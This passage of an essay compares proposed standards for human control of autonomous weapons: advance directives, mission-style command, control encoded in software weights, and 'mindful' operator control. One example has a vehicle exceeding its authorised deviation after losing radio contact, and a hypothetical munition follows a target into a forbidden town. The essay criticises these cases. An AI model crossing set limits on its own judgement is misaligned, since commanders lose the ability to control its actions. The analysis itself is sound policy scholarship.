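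Devitt's less controversial examples include a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship. If a directive authorises an attack on that ship and the torpedo follows the directive, a person has commanded the attack even if nobody can reach the torpedo under water. The same attack would not meet Devitt's conditions if the commander's staff had withheld relevant facts, such as the presence of prisoners on board, before she signed the directive. A patient's consent can be challenged if doctors misinformed her, and Devitt thinks a misled commander likewise lacks the autonomy that moral responsibility requires.

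This account sets demanding conditions for authorising an attack in advance, and it explains what is wrong with a hurried signature. But Devitt reports a serious problem with the medical model. There is ample evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and rarely match what the patient imagined. She warns armed forces to take this evidence seriously. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few authorised functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement.

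That reply addresses only part of the problem, because a machine may follow its directive exactly and still be wrong about its surroundings. In another of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports an enemy truck ahead with 95 percent confidence, but the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. A directive that authorises attacks on trucks would then authorise the machine to attack cardboard, or something worse. The commander could forbid attacks near schools, but the radar-seeking munition could not detect a school unless somebody had put it on its map.

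### Command by delegation

Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" differently. They base it on mission command, in which a subordinate chooses the method, and that subordinate may be a person or a machine. A machine may also divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

Their best argument is that a rule requiring constant supervision depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If the link fails, so does the rule, whereas a machine that has already been given its purpose and limits can carry on. This counts against defining human control as direct supervision, but they adopted that definition themselves. They had first found four common elements in the literature: training and information, a means of intervention, reliable design, and accountability throughout the weapon's life. Only intervention depends on a link during the attack.

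#### The detour

The paper illustrates the concept with a medical evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander puts him in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers her three routes. She chooses the second, which runs under trees, and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. If a deviation would add more than five percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify her and make a recommendation.

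The vehicle is raising too much dust, so it slows down. This adds two or three percent, which is within its authority. It then finds a fallen tree across the track, and the way around would add seven percent. It sends a message but has entered an area without radio contact, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news while the vehicle is on its way and approves.

On a one-hour journey, the five percent limit is three minutes and the seven percent detour is four minutes and 12 seconds. Few commanders would object to exceeding the limit by 72 seconds to save a life. Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as what one would expect of a good human subordinate and describe the loss of contact as a reason to relax constraints that hinder the mission.

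The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a loitering munition has orders to destroy a launcher and stay out of the fishing town. It loses its link just as the launcher drives 100 metres past the first houses. If the munition treats the boundary the way the vehicle treated its five percent, it follows the launcher into the town. The commander can't usefully approve or reject this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues want legal and ethical guardrails, and would presumably count the boundary among them. The commander would have to tell the machine beforehand which limits it may relax and which it may never cross, but they don't show her doing so in their story.

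They consider increased autonomy a necessary condition for meaningful human command, because a machine with few possible actions can't interpret a commander's intent. Their wording would therefore also exclude a drone that an operator steers by hand until impact, although people control it more closely than almost any other weapon. No safety rule should exclude such a drone, so the concept works better as advice on how to use capable machines than as a minimum standard for all weapons.

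#### Trust in the table

R. J. Bunker had assessed in 2020 which principles of mission command apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues revised his answers:

| Principle | Bunker's answer | Answer of Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, in the sense that the commander can have confidence in how the machine works |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
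| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The first row, on mutual trust, creates a problem for the last two, on initiative and risk acceptance. In explaining Australian doctrine, Hepworth and colleagues write that initiative needs trust between commanders and subordinates to succeed, and that accepting risk requires them to develop trust in each other. If mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, the table needs an explanation of how initiative and risk acceptance can apply to them.

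They answer that one-way trust can take its place. The vehicle does not trust anyone, but the commander can trust it because engineers have tested it and the army has certified it. They claim only that this can "possibly be sufficient" in their example, if the vehicle remains reliable and people keep overseeing it.

This is a fair reply where initiative is concerned. A human subordinate needs to trust his commander partly because he fears punishment if he departs from the plan and fails. A machine has no such fear, so it doesn't need that reassurance. But the commander needs evidence that the machine will depart from the plan only when she would want it to, and testing can provide some of this evidence.

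The reply works less well for risk. A machine can calculate that a route carries a ten percent chance of detection, but accepting that risk also means being willing to answer for the result, and that responsibility remains with the commander. The answer in that row should probably be "yes" for estimating risk and "no" for accepting it.

A commander who leaves the method to a lieutenant also trusts him to refuse an unlawful order and to tell her when her plan no longer makes sense. Confidence in a machine can't replace that trust, so she has to think of more in advance when she delegates to one. Finally, requiring people to keep overseeing the vehicle brings back some of the supervision that the new term was meant to replace.

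### Control built into the software

Annett and Giordano would also set human intentions in advance, but would build them into the software rather than give them to it as orders. They argue that human approval of each strike is not enough, because by then algorithms may already have moved the forces and ranked the targets. Stopping for approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose Synthesized Command and Control, which would translate the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into constraints and weights that shape every automated decision.

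They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, like the mixture of low and high notes in a piece of music. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's purpose and policy limits. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, *W*, determines how strongly each part of the system's activity, *A*, appears in what it actually does, *S*. The simplest way to write this is:

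*S(f) = W(f) × A(f)*

Suppose the drones' tendency to stay on course for the launchers has a strength of 10 and a weight of 1, while their tendency to chase newly detected objects has a strength of 8 and a weight of 0.25. Multiplying strength by weight gives 10 and 2, so the drones mostly keep to their task. If the commander expects new launchers to appear, she could raise the second weight to 0.75. This increases the second result to 6, and the drones turn aside more readily.

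This wording allows a force to fight all night without asking anyone for approval, as long as the weights and constraints in its software express what the commander wanted. It rules out a force whose software narrows the choices by its own criteria and then asks a person to press "approve".

The diagnosis is convincing and fits the DASH experiments, in which battle managers could look at only a few of the options their software produced. The remedy is less developed. In the text, *S* is the system's realised behaviour, but the caption to the article's diagram calls it "supervisory constraints". An engineer would need to know which is meant, because realised behaviour is an output of the calculation, while supervisory constraints would be an input set by people.

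The speed of a change also doesn't show how important it is. The software should give overwhelming weight to a child stepping in front of a truck, which is a sudden local event, but an attractive new target may appear just as suddenly and deserve no weight. Annett and Giordano let the weights depend on context and risk, and they include separate constraints, but then these largely determine what the software does and the spectrum adds little. A weight that only discourages attacks on a town also can't replace a prohibition.

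Annett and Giordano write that authority itself becomes "encoded, distributed, and executed across the architecture". In military doctrine, authority belongs to a person. Software can apply the limits a commander sets, but somebody else usually translates her intent into numbers, and may do it badly. In the earlier example with the launcher and the radar, "A comes first" could mean two different things, and the programmer had to pick one. Annett and Giordano accept that responsibility must extend to the people who configure the system. In their other article, *Losing the Loop*, they also call for compulsory human checkpoints, which would give the commander a chance to discover such a mistake.

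### A mindful operator

Holland Michel wants to keep "human control" but replace "meaningful" with "mindful". He thinks "meaningful" is too vague and too passive. A force can have the infrastructure of control, such as a way to intervene and an accountable chain of command, without anyone being obliged to use it. Under mindful control, the person using the weapon must be present, conscious and undistracted, and must decide by deliberate judgement.

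He includes what psychologists call metacognition, an awareness of one's own state of mind. A mindful operator notices when she is too tired to decide or when prejudice may be affecting how she sees a target. The weapon's screen could help by requiring her to check other sources for signs of civilians before she can approve an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether she was attentive and whether she trusted the machine uncritically.

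An operator who makes that check and then approves the strike satisfies this wording, but one who approves every strike out of habit does not, even if he has a working abort button and plenty of time. On this point the wording is clearer than the American rule on design, and it addresses the weakness of requiring only that people *can* understand a weapon.

The mindfulness standard has difficulty with the attack on the third radar, where the operator could have paid perfect attention but had no camera. Mindfulness can make him aware that he lacks information, but it can't provide that information. He could abort the flight for that reason, but then the standard would rule out most munitions of this type. Defence against mortar rounds raises a similar problem. Holland Michel writes that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act", but an operator who takes his time will be too late to stop the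 rounds.

Holland Michel calls mindfulness a measurable standard, but investigators can record what an operator clicked more easily than what she was thinking, so a force might measure only how many seconds she spent on the screen. One reader of his article doubted that armed forces would follow the principle when bypassing it offered a tactical advantage. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed "meaningful human deliberation" instead, which also puts reasoning at the centre. Holland Michel prefers his own term because it keeps the word "control". He concedes that it may be too late to change the diplomatic vocabulary, and suggests at least using mindfulness to test whether control is meaningful.
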